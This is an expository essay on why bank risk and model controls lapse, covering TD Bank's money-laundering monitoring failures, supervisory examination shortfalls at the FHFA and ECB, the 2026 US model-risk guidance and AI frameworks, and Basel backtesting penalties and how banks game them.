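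From 2014 to late 2022 the bank added no new scenarios and removed at least nine. It also left whole categories of payment out of the system, including domestic electronic transfers between banks and most cheques. The system therefore did not monitor 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, or about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. Many of these payments were low-risk, so the figures don't show how much crime took place. But the bank had raised its risk rating for domestic electronic transfers in 2012, mainly because nobody monitored them, and it continued to leave them out.

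Even the monitoring the bank added could be useless. In 2020 it applied two existing scenarios to Zelle, a service for sending money by phone. These flagged more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers within five days. Personal customers could send no more than $10,000 through Zelle in thirty days, so the scenarios almost never applied. The next year executives told the OCC, accurately, that the bank was monitoring Zelle with scenarios.

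Senior managers expected every department to keep its budget flat from year to year, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on its American anti-money-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. In 2019 executives looking for savings postponed a project to develop new scenarios, and the bank never completed it.

Many employees still took the warnings seriously. One money laundering network moved about $474 million through the bank, much of it in cash, and branch staff reported huge daily deposits and said they felt uncomfortable. The team that handled their reports was understaffed. In August 2020, a manager allowed the team to tell branches to stop reporting customers who had already triggered alerts, unless their behaviour changed or continued beyond 60 days. Several branch employees took this to mean that the bank accepted the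 activity.

Regular reports on unusually large cheque purchases also named companies in the network. The executive who received them did not read them carefully because she assumed colleagues were getting them too, when she was the only recipient.

The bank had let some of these controls lapse. Around 2011 it switched off its scenarios for large business cash deposits, intending to recalibrate them, and left them off until late 2022. The Department of Justice calculates that one of them would have raised about 161 alerts on a second network's main account and 271 on accounts the first network controlled. By 2018 staff had also mostly stopped testing whether thresholds were too high. The bank never had special scenarios for high-risk customers, although the OCC had told it in 2015 to improve its monitoring of them.

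TD Bank paid $37.5 million in 2013 for failing to report suspicious activity in time despite numerous alerts, but the penalty did not lead to lasting fixes. The bank later pleaded guilty in a Justice Department money laundering case and agreed to a federal monitor and a $434 billion cap on the assets of its American banks, according to Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024).

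### Fewer and better alerts

TD's managers were right that too many alerts can do harm. A consultant told the bank in 2019 that outdated settings produced so many alerts that staff had less time for high-risk customers. Suppose the bank in the earlier example finds a way to drop 8,000 of its 10,000 alerts. Some of the dropped alerts will be true, and the bank will lose those cases. But true alerts will make up a larger share of the remaining 2,000. Suppose this reduces the miss rate from 30% to 20%. As long as the bank drops no more than 12 of the 100 true alerts, it will still catch more crime than before, because 80% of 88 is just over 70, and it will have a fifth as many alerts to review.

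The bank can't know how many true alerts it dropped unless it checks. If it reviewed a random sample of about 1,650 of the 8,000 dropped alerts and found no true ones, it could be 95% confident that it had dropped no more than 12 true alerts. Even with this sample, the team would review fewer than 40% as many alerts as before. Experienced people should do the checking, since very rare cases are easy to miss. TD cut alerts while neglecting this kind of test, so it didn't know how many true alerts it had lost.

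### Planted cases, second readers and rotation

A bank can also plant test cases, which are invented alerts with a known answer. Airport screening systems similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Planting enough test cases to make true alerts common would add a lot of work. The bank would have to add 1,000 invented alerts to its 10,000 to raise the share of true ones from 1% to 10%, and 9,800 to raise it to 50%.

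The experimental results are not very encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways of reducing misses, including slower responses and pairs of searchers working together. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. Extra false alarms are a problem in breast screening, but a bank can probably accept more of them if a second analyst checks before anyone closes an account.

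Rewards may help somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward. A bank that pays analysts by the number of alerts they close is rewarding volume rather than detection.

Planted cases let a bank measure its miss rate, which it otherwise cannot see, even if they don't make anyone more attentive. With 50 planted cases, a team that misses 7% would overlook three or four, and one that misses 30% would overlook about 15. That makes it worth planting a few each month. They should look like current crimes, or the team will learn to recognise the tests.

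A second reader helps most when the two readers work separately. If each independently misses 30% of true cases, both will miss only 9% of them. In practice the gain is smaller because both readers will tend to miss the same difficult cases. A bank could limit the cost by giving second readings only to its riskiest alerts and a random sample of the others.

Rotating people between tasks during the day should help with attention that fades over hours, but it won't help with rare cases if the next task is as repetitive. New people won't necessarily stop an institution from tolerating breaches either. JPMorgan replaced its chief risk officer and appointed one for the investment office in January 2012, just as the breaches began. The office's new risk chief had never managed risk at the bank, had worked for the head of the office, and was still learning the job when the portfolio tripled.

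### Deadlines that require a decision

After the losses, JPMorgan gave the investment office 260 limits and required staff to tell senior managers, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, about any breach that exceeded a limit by 30% or lasted three days. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations doubted that this would help much, since notices of the January breach had already reached Dimon. It preferred a rule requiring someone to investigate the cause of a breach and end it within a few days by reducing the position rather than raising the limit.

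That rule is better, but it is too rigid when the limit itself is wrong. A deadline should require the bank to either reduce the risk or formally accept it, with a written reason from someone who does not profit from the position. Automatic penalties can help enforce the deadline when people avoid choosing. The bank should also track whether the time from warning to action is growing.

Replacing a model during a breach needs a stricter rule, because it can end the warning without reducing the risk. The bank could report the old model's results beside the new one's for six months and keep the old limit in force until independent reviewers have explained the difference. At JPMorgan, the old model would have shown the investment office continuously over its own limit from mid-January, and over the limit for the entire bank in each month from February to May, including the weeks in March when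 the traders made some of their largest purchases.

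## Outside supervisors and the limits of their attention

A supervisor has advantages over a bank's own reviewers, but it has only a few specialists for a very large number of models, and it can miss things for the same reasons a bank does. The OCC's examiners had nothing to gain from ignoring JPMorgan's limit breaches, yet they apparently asked no questions about them at the time.

### What a supervisor can add

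A supervisor can compare banks with one another. Suppose ten banks lend to the same 500 medium-sized firms. Nine of them put the average probability of default near 0.4%, and the tenth puts it at 0.2%. The tenth bank expects one default a year and probably sees two, a difference so small that the bank could take a very long time to detect its error from its own records. A supervisor with all ten sets of estimates can spot the outlier before any firm defaults. The study of German banks discussed earlier found low estimates in a similar way, by comparing different figures for the same firm.

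Comparing banks' models does not help a supervisor find a mistake that every bank makes. A supervisor who compared American subprime lenders' models in 2005 would probably have found that they closely agreed, because none of them accounted for the questions loan officers had stopped asking borrowers.

A supervisor also has the legal power to order a repair, fine the bank or withdraw permission to use the model, whereas a validator who thinks a model is wrong has to persuade managers who may outrank them. The supervisor's examiners also don't earn a bonus from the loans.

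In other respects, supervisors are much like the banks they oversee. They need the same scarce statisticians, whom they usually pay less, and their budgets are also limited. They depend on the banks' own validators and auditors, who produce much of what an examiner reads. If those people have stopped finding problems, the examiner may find none either. A supervisor can also neglect its own models, as the FHFA's modelling office did.

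### Four models a year

In 2020 the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) Office of Inspector General evaluated how the agency had examined Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's models from 2014 to 2019. The office counted targeted examinations. The FHFA describes a targeted examination as "a deep or comprehensive assessment" of an important area.

| | Fannie Mae | Freddie Mac | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
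| Models in early 2019 | 291 | 129 | 420 |
| High-risk models | 97 | 23 | 120 |
| High-risk models examined, 2014–2019 | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| Examinations completed | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Examinations completed in the planned yearly cycle | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Years to examine every high-risk model once, at that rate | 39 | 15 | 30 |

About six examiners a year did this work, on average. At four models a year, they would need 30 years to examine all 120 once. The FHFA objected that 21 of Fannie Mae's high-risk models were still in development, but without those, one pass would still take about 25 years. Either figure is far too long for models that change often. Fannie Mae changed the version of one high-risk model in each of the six years, so an examiner who looked at it once would have seen only one of several versions.

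Officials blamed the budget, which they said a former director had held flat. The inspector general did not accept this explanation. By law, the FHFA can charge the companies it supervises for the reasonable cost of examining them, and the division responsible had not asked for more examiners in its budget requests for 2015 to 2019. It obtained ten new posts in 2019 but used none of them to add model examiners to the teams at the two companies.

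The lead examiners also said they were comfortable with so few examinations because they relied on the companies' own model risk teams. Such reliance is reasonable when a supervisor has tested those teams and found them sound. But the FHFA had examined each company's model risk management only once in the six years, Freddie Mac's in 2015 and Fannie Mae's in 2017. Both times it found deficiencies and required the company to correct them, and one company had still not finished by the time of the evaluation.

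The FHFA replied that the evaluation left out its ongoing monitoring and its examinations in other areas, such as credit and market risk. The inspector general answered that it had counted those examinations whenever they covered a high-risk model, and that monitoring does not assess models in depth. But the inspector general never measured the monitoring, so the 30-year figure applies only to deep examinations, and the evaluation cannot show how many of the other 96 models got a lighter check.

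The evaluation also doesn't show that oversight declined, because it gives only totals for the six years. Earlier audits by the same office suggest that, if anything, oversight improved. They found that the FHFA completed fewer than half of the targeted examinations of all kinds that it planned at Fannie Mae for 2012 to 2015, and that its completion of planned examinations improved from 2016 to 2018. The FHFA adopted instructions for examining models in 2013, but the division never required its examiners to use them and had none of its own until January 2020. Deep coverage of high-risk models seems to have been low throughout, which suggests that the FHFA never properly established this control.

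The findings of a later evaluation look much better at first. The FHFA Office of Inspector General's *FHFA Completed Examination Work* (2023) looked at seven models that the two companies used to predict default and early repayment on affordable housing loans. Examiners had covered all seven between January 2020 and October 2022.

Seven out of seven is not comparable with 24 out of 120, though, because the later count included monitoring and follow-up of old findings, which the earlier one left out. The inspector general also did not assess the quality of examination work, and treated it as sufficient if examiners had planned, completed and documented it. The result gives some support to the FHFA's complaint that monitoring reaches models that targeted examinations miss, but it does not show that the FHFA had fixed the shortage of deep examinations.

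### What a small sample can tell a supervisor

Examining every high-risk model every three years would have meant 40 models a year. At the pace of 2014 to 2019, that would have taken about 60 model examiners instead of six. One lead examiner had a team of about 40 for all subjects, so hiring 60 for models alone was unrealistic.

A supervisor can still learn a lot from a few examinations. Suppose 12 of the 120 high-risk models have a serious fault, and examiners always find the fault when they look at a faulty model. If they choose 24 models at random, they have a 94% chance of finding at least one faulty model, but on average they find only 2.4 of the 12. Six examiners can therefore establish that a company's own checks are failing, but they can't find most of the faults. Once they have found two or three, the useful next step is for the supervisor to make the company recheck the remaining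 models and then to test a sample of its work.

The FHFA chose which models to examine based on how risky it thought they were and what it had examined before. This is a good way to find faults, but the results are a poor guide to the models nobody examined. Choosing even one of each year's four models at random would have given some evidence about the unexamined models.

### How the ECB caught up

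When the ECB took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in November 2014, it inherited models that national authorities had approved under their own readings of the rules. In 2016 it launched a targeted review to bring all of them up to one standard. Its inspectors raised an average of about 29 findings per investigation.

Some of the worst results concerned the people who were supposed to catch errors. The ECB reported that every investigation of models of counterparty credit risk, the risk that a trading partner fails to pay, produced at least one finding on validation or governance, and that in 60% of cases the findings were severe. The organisation and work of validation teams were also among the most common subjects of findings when the ECB reviewed how banks managed their models in general. It concluded that banks needed to strengthen independent validation further.

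Inspectors also found many problems with models for loans to larger companies and other banks. These borrowers seldom default, so banks have little data of their own and must use outside data. Some banks had trouble finding data that represented their own loans. In 96% of the investigations of these models, inspectors raised at least one severe finding about the estimates of default probability or of losses after default, which is consistent with the earlier arithmetic on rare defaults.

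More than 40% of the ECB's binding orders gave the bank 12 to 18 months to fix the problems, and about a third allowed longer. The ECB estimated that its restrictions on faulty models and the model changes it approved during the review would raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the models by 12%, or about €275 billion, which implies a previous total of about €2.3 trillion. Banks must hold total capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets, so the increase corresponds to about €22 billion of extra capital, before any additional buffers. The average bank's main capital ratio fell by 0.71 percentage points.

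The 12% increase does not measure how much banks' models had decayed. Part of it is temporary, because some restrictions end when the bank completes its repairs. A bank could also receive a finding for following its national supervisor's earlier reading of the rules, without having let anything lapse. The public totals do not separate such cases from weakened controls.

Even so, the review is the clearest evidence so far that supervisors can restore oversight across a whole banking system. More frequent visits do not seem to explain the result. The ECB carried out 200 investigations at 65 banks over five years, or about 0.6 per bank per year. The FHFA completed 1.75 targeted examinations per company per year, nearly three times as many, though the comparison is rough because the two kinds of inspection differ in size. The number of visits probably mattered less than the ECB's decisions to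 concentrate on the most important credit models, use a common method at every bank, and follow up with binding deadlines and higher capital requirements.

The ECB carried out this work as a temporary special project. Under its looser October 2026 rules, keeping the models at the 2021 standard depends more on the validation teams that the review criticised.

### The American guidance of 2011 and 2026

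American supervisors made a more drastic change in April 2026, when the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC rewrote their guidance to banks on model risk. Four differences from the old guidance bear on whether oversight lasts.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Review interval | A review of each model at least once a year, and full validation at a fixed interval that the bank chose | No interval. Timing depends on the model's purpose and method, how often it changes, and limits in the data |
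| Failure to comply | Expectations without the force of law | An explicit promise that non-compliance alone will not lead to criticism. Supervisors can still act on violations of law and unsafe practices |
| Size of bank | No threshold at the Federal Reserve or the OCC. The FDIC applied the guidance from 2017 to banks with over $1 billion in assets | Mainly for banks with over $30 billion. Smaller banks are generally outside it unless they have unusual exposure to model risk |
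| Generative and agentic AI | No mention. The definition covered quantitative methods that produce quantitative estimates | Outside the scope, though other AI models remain inside it |

The second row changed less than it appears to, because in 2021 the agencies had already adopted rules that stopped examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance. The 2026 text cites those rules in a footnote. The promise may still matter inside banks, because a validator who wanted staff for an overdue review could once show managers a document that called for yearly reviews, but no longer can.

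The lack of a set review interval matters more. People usually notice a lapse because somebody has missed a date. If the supervisor sets no date and the bank's own policy is vague, nothing becomes overdue, which is how the FHFA's modelling office stopped its checks without breaking its own procedures. A bank with a firm policy of its own avoids this problem, but the banks most likely to let reviews slip are probably also the most likely to have a vague policy.

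The change is a deliberate relaxation, which the agencies made openly, on a known date and with stated reasons. They cite fifteen years of supervisory experience, comments from the industry and advances in modelling, and they want each bank to match its effort to its risks. The OCC (2026) also presented the change as the next step after its earlier relief for community banks. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reports that, under the earlier step, examiners will not criticise a community bank solely for how often it validates models, provided the frequency suits its risks.

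These are decent reasons, since ranking models by risk can reduce damage without extra staff. But that gain depends on accurate ratings, and a bank that wants less work has an incentive to rate its models as low-risk, so someone outside the bank has to check. The agencies have made it harder for examiners to insist on accurate ratings, and the OCC also withdrew the model risk booklet from its examiners' handbook. When the ECB loosened its own rules, it kept a limit on capital reductions, but the American guidance has no similar limit.

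Some critics worry more about what examiners can still do when they find a problem. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the agencies to scrap other recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks formally and to escalate a criticism, warning that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI.

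For models in general, the objection is strongest when outcomes take a long time to appear. Supervisors can still act on unsafe practices under the 2026 guidance, but if an examiner has to show that a faulty model already threatens the bank's finances, there may be no proof until borrowers default. Inspections are useful largely because they can catch errors before then.

### Generative and agentic AI

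The agencies left out generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks, such as starting a payment, with some independence. They said they did so because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They told banks to rely on their own risk management to decide what controls such systems need.

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must now sort out many concerns about AI by themselves. A more sympathetic American Banker article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the exclusion does not relieve banks of their duty to manage the risks. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies.

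The agencies' reason is only partly convincing. Detailed tests written for the AI models of early 2026 would have gone out of date within months. But the agencies could still have asked for a list of the systems in use, a named owner for each, and critics with the standing to get a system changed, because none of these depends on how the systems work.

In April the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI (OCC, 2026). The request would let banks and others comment before the agencies decide on new guidance. It had apparently not appeared by 9 July, when the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described it as planned.

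PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that examiners had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter as saying that by October regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain the risks. So supervisors were paying more attention to AI in the same year that they removed its newest forms from their written guidance on models.

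On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for these questions, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC takes the term "super intelligence" from a recent executive order and uses it for what people ordinarily call AI, not only for systems more intelligent than humans.

The framework has sixteen components, including testing, vendor risk, performance monitoring and human control. Its most useful idea is to rank a system by the harm it could cause and how much it can do without a person, rather than by how advanced it is. For example, a simple agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts (OCC, 2026).

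The framework sets no requirements, however. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the framework does not even establish supervisory expectations for banks. A bank "may" document what a system is permitted to do and assess each use before deployment. The frequency and independence of checks may also vary with how quickly the system changes and how much the bank depends on a vendor. An examiner therefore has a good list of questions but no agreed standard for judging an answer inadequate.

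State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group has also published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI. These are optional too, and could matter most for small banks, which the federal guidance on model risk now largely leaves out.

### The rules in Britain and Canada

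Britain and Canada each approach AI differently from the United States. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, has applied model risk principles since May 2024. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so a bank cannot exclude a language model merely because it produces words. The PRA also expects each bank to make a named senior manager accountable for model risk.

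Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published a revised guideline in September 2025 that takes effect on 1 May 2027. It explicitly covers AI and machine learning. It applies to insurers and trust companies as well as banks, while the previous version applied only to institutions that take deposits.

The differences are smaller on the other points. Britain and Canada both let the frequency of review depend on a model's risk, so the United States is not unusual in dropping a fixed interval. Britain also limits its principles to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements, which leaves out many small banks. The British principles and the Canadian guideline are also not laws themselves, although supervisors in both countries expect banks to follow them and can press a bank that does not.

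The American approach stands apart because it combines federal guidance on model risk that does not cover language models with a promise to large banks that departing from the guidance on their other models will not by itself bring criticism. A bank in Toronto will have to include language models in its model risk framework from next May. It is too early to know which approach works better, because the Canadian guideline has not taken effect. Its broad rule could turn out to be mostly paperwork if OSFI lacks the specialists to examine what banks send it.

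### Examiner numbers

The FDIC's review of Signature Bank's failure in March 2023 shows how understaffed a bank supervisor can be. Since 2020, an average of about 40% of the FDIC's posts for examining large banks in the New York region had been vacant or filled by temporary staff. The FDIC acknowledged that the shortage had affected the timeliness and quality of its examinations of Signature.

After Silicon Valley Bank failed in the same month, the Federal Reserve reached a similar conclusion about its own resources. Between 2016 and 2022 its supervisory staff shrank by 3% while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%, so assets per supervisor rose by about 41%. This is a crude measure of workload because a bank with twice the assets does not have twice as many models, but there is no sign that banks had become simpler to examine.

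In April 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's model showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank by more than its own limit allowed. The bank responded by changing the model's assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits, which reduced the measured risk but not the actual risk. JPMorgan had ended a breach of a risk limit in much the same way ten years earlier.

The Federal Reserve's examiners issued a formal finding on the bank's management of interest rate risk in November 2022, about seven months after the change and four months before the failure. More examiners might have issued it sooner, but staffing was not the whole problem. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, and the examiners had not forced it to act on them.

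Staffing has since tightened. In early 2025 the FDIC withdrew job offers to more than 200 new examiners because of a federal hiring freeze, and that spring it planned to cut its workforce by about a fifth. New examiners usually need three or four years to qualify, so those recruits would have been ready to lead examinations around 2028 or 2029. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, told staff that the supervision division in Washington would shrink by about 30%, to roughly 350 people, by the end of 2026. That figure excludes most of the Federal Reserve's examiners, who work at its regional banks.

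These numbers cover all supervisory staff, so they don't measure how many people who understand models have left. Losing a handful of them could be serious. The FHFA had about six model examiners for two of the largest financial companies in the world. If two of those examiners had resigned, reviewing every high-risk model once would have taken 45 years instead of 30.

Supervisors may be able to make up some of the difference with AI. The OCC thinks AI can make bank supervision more efficient, and used it to help prepare the November framework, which a person then reviewed, edited and approved. Software could also compare ten banks' estimates for the same borrowers continuously and cheaply. But somebody would still have to find out why one bank's figures were low and make the bank change them, and supervisors were already short of people for that work.

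## Controls that do not depend on someone staying alert

Most bank controls stop working when people stop attending to them. If nobody revalidates a model, the bank keeps using it, and if nobody responds to a breached limit, the traders keep their positions. A few controls instead make the bank pay more or lose a permission unless somebody acts.

A control that does not depend on someone staying alert needs a trigger that staff can measure without much judgment and a consequence that follows without a new decision. That consequence should also fall on whoever could fix the problem. JPMorgan's risk limits had a measurable trigger but no automatic consequence for the traders, who could keep buying until a manager chose to stop them.

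### The Basel backtest

The best-documented automatic control is the backtest in the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), which applies to banks that use their own value-at-risk models to set capital for trading losses. Every quarter, the bank counts its exceptions, the days on which it lost more than its 99% forecast, over the past 250 trading days (about a year). An accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions.

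The count puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone and sets a multiplier. The bank multiplies its modelled risk by this number to get its capital requirement.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier, 1996 | Multiplier, current standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 |
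| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The penalties have hardly changed in proportion under the current multipliers, which come from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. Five exceptions still raise the requirement by 13%, and ten raise it by a third. The multipliers look gentler because they apply to a different measure, expected shortfall, which is the average loss on the worst days.

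The Committee chose the increases to make up for the model's error. Five exceptions in 250 days mean the forecast covered only 98% of days. If trading results follow a normal distribution, a forecast that covers 99% of days is about 1.14 times as large as one that covers 98%, and 3 × 1.14 is about 3.4.

The 1996 version leaves the supervisor some discretion. In the yellow zone, the supervisor may waive the increase if the bank proves that its model is sound. In the red zone, the supervisor should raise the multiplier automatically, except in the most extraordinary circumstances. If the bank offers no evidence, by default it holds more capital.

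The current rules also cover neglect. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* counts a day as an exception if either the forecast or the trading result is missing. A bank that stopped backtesting would reach the red zone in ten trading days. The FHFA's modelling office suspended its backtests in 2021, and no penalty followed.

### How often a bad model stays green

If a model's true chance of an exception on any day is *p*, and days are independent, the probability of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is:

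P(k) = C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. Adding up the probabilities gives the chance of each zone.

| True coverage | Average exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

A model with twice as many exceptions as it should have stays in the green zone in 44% of years, and has about a 19% chance of staying there two years running. One with three times as many stays green in about one year in eight. An accurate model leaves the green zone in about one year in nine.

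If the yellow zone began at four exceptions, the test would miss the 98% model in only 26% of years, but it would falsely flag accurate models in 24%. The Committee used three zones because no single threshold keeps both errors low.

Ordinary false alarms, though, add less than 2% to an accurate model's capital requirement over the long run, because its multiplier averages about 3.05 over all the possible counts.

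### Restrictions that last until the repair

Few models produce a result every day, so supervisors also need controls that start with an inspection. The ECB can respond to a defect in three ways. A recommendation is not binding and has no deadline. An obligation requires the bank to fix the defect by a set date, and the ECB may revoke permission to use the model if the bank misses that date. A limitation immediately restricts the model's use or changes its output, for instance by barring it from certain portfolios or adding to the capital requirement. It normally stays in force until the ECB confirms in writing that the bank has made the repairs tied to it.

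Suppose the small-firm model underestimates losses, and the ECB adds 20% to a capital requirement of €100 million. If everyone forgets about the model, the bank keeps holding the extra €20 million. Once the bank has fixed the model, it has a strong reason to remind the ECB to lift the add-on. If the ECB had only made a recommendation, the bank would have little reason to remind the ECB about it. Every bank in the ECB's review of general model management received recommendations, but only some received binding obligations.

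A limitation may not get the model repaired. If capital costs the bank 8% a year, the add-on costs €1.6 million a year. A €400,000 repair would pay for itself in three months, but a €10 million repair would take more than six years, and the bank might prefer to keep the add-on. The extra capital would still protect it against losses, but the bank would keep charging some borrowers the wrong price. An add-on therefore works best with an obligation to repair the model by a deadline, although somebody at the ECB would have to be willing to revoke the bank's permission to use the model if it missed that deadline.

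### Permissions that lapse

Some rules automatically end permission to use a model. Under the current Basel standard, a trading desk loses the use of its own model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in a year, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. It must then calculate its capital requirement with the regulators' standard formula, which usually gives a higher figure. To get its model back, the desk must meet the exception limits over the past 12 months and pass a separate test of whether its risk model's profits and losses match those from the bank's pricing systems.

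The whole bank can also lose permission if desks that still qualify account for less than 10% of its capital requirement for market risk, a share it must check each quarter.

These limits are lenient, so the test mainly removes very bad models. A desk whose 99% forecast covers only 95% of days would average 12.5 exceptions a year, five times the expected number, and would still pass the 99% test about 52% of the time.

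A bank could set an expiry date for models that produce too few outcomes to backtest. Suppose validators must renew permission to use the small-firm model every three years, and if they don't, loan officers must decide every case by hand. The lending department would then want each revalidation finished as much as it wanted the first validation finished.

A bank with a backlog might never let the expiry dates take effect. The invented bank with 183 overdue models could not switch them all off at once, so managers would grant extensions in bulk or validators would renew permissions after a quick look. A milder first step, such as a lower lending limit from the expiry date, is easier to enforce. Any extension should have its own end date.

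### How banks respond to the trigger

Backtesting gives a bank a reason to forecast accurately, but a bank that is short of capital also has a reason to understate its risk now and accept a possible penalty later. The penalty is small enough to make this tempting. With normally distributed results, a model with 98% coverage gives a value-at-risk about 12% too low. Its multiplier averages about 3.32 over the possible numbers of exceptions, compared with 3.05 for an accurate model, so the bank's capital requirement is still about 4% lower on average. The figure for a 97% model is almost the same. The bank saves the full 12% until the exceptions accumulate. This calculation leaves out the burden of closer inspection and the risk of losing permission, which may deter banks more than the multiplier does.

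There is good evidence that some banks understated risk. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studied large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013. An accurate model should average 0.63 exceptions a quarter. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. Banks with low equity also adjusted their forecasts less to recent market volatility, which suggests how they kept their risk figures down.

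The same shocks may instead have damaged both banks' equity and their models. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared banks just below and just above the line between green and yellow. Those just below have a lot to lose from another exception, while those just above have already incurred much of the cost. Model quality should not jump at that line, yet banks just above it had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter. This makes deliberate understatement more likely, though exceptions also cluster, so a bank that has just had several may have more without deliberately understating its risk.

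In calm periods, banks tended to overstate their risk instead. The six largest Canadian banks had only two exceptions in 7,354 trading days, when accurate models would have produced about 74. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, estimated that these banks overstated their risk by 19% to 79%. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, found that before the financial crisis, large American banks' average forecasts were roughly twice as high as they needed to be.

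A high forecast raises a bank's capital requirement, but it also keeps the bank out of the yellow zone. That may be one motive for inflating it, although Pérignon and colleagues also point to extreme caution and to banks underestimating how far losses in one business offset gains in another. An inflated forecast makes the backtest much less useful. If value-at-risk is twice as high as it should be, the bank can double its risk and still expect only 2.5 exceptions a year, and the backtest would still be green in about 89% of years.

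Banks could also pass the test by choosing which profits to count. Suppose a bank forecasts a maximum loss of €10 million, loses €12 million on its positions and earns €3 million in fees. If it includes the fees, it records a loss of €9 million and no exception. *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management* (Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson, 2010) found that most banks tested their models against results that included fees and trades made during the day, and that this could lead supervisors to accept badly specified models. The current standard excludes fees and requires two counts of exceptions, one using the actual result and one assuming that the bank held the previous day's positions unchanged. The higher count applies.

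The Basel Committee has tried to anticipate other tricks by forbidding banks to assign traders across several desks merely to improve their chances of passing the tests. A bank can also replace the model, as JPMorgan did in 2012 while it was breaching its limit.

Banks' market risk models still needed close inspection after years of backtesting. The ECB's targeted review identified about 900 problems with these models at 31 banks, according to *ECB's Trim found 900 flaws with 31 banks' market risk models*. About 60% of the review's market risk investigations found at least one high-severity defect in the value-at-risk method, and defects in the backtesting itself were among the most common findings.

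### The pandemic relief of 2020

The error rates above assume that exceptions are independent, but in March 2020 they clearly weren't. Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, report that nine large American banks had 57 exceptions in the first quarter, an average of 6.3 each and about ten times the normal rate. The higher multipliers would have raised American banks' capital requirements by $3.3 billion. Banks might then have sold assets or stopped trading to reduce them, making the market crash worse.

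Supervisors intervened within weeks. American regulators let certain banks keep the multiplier that had applied on 31 December 2019 (OCC, 2020), and later excluded all exceptions that occurred from 6 to 27 March. The ECB lowered a separate multiplier it controlled to cancel the increase (ECB, 2020).

Britain let banks offset the increase in their main capital requirement by holding less capital for risks outside the model. In an example in the PRA's *Temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (2020), a bank goes from four exceptions to ten, and its main requirement rises from 1,000 to 1,333. Its requirement for risks outside the model falls from 400 to 67, so the total stays at 1,400. A bank could therefore enter the red zone, where the increase was supposed to be automatic, without having to hold more capital.

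There was a good case for relief. Abboud and colleagues ran simple benchmark models on an equal mix of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. Even the best one had six exceptions in the quarter, so an alarm did not prove that a bank's model was bad. But the same method had eleven exceptions when its data was a week old and its parameters dated from 2019. Slow updating is a defect that banks can fix, and Abboud and colleagues cite evidence that banks' trading-desk models were slow to take in new information. Nor does the banks' average of 6.3 exceptions establish that every bank's model was as good as the best benchmark.

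Relief during a crisis does more harm than it seems to, because most exceptions happen in crises. In Begley and colleagues' sample, banks averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. If supervisors excuse exceptions in every crisis, banks have less reason to build models that adapt quickly when markets fall.

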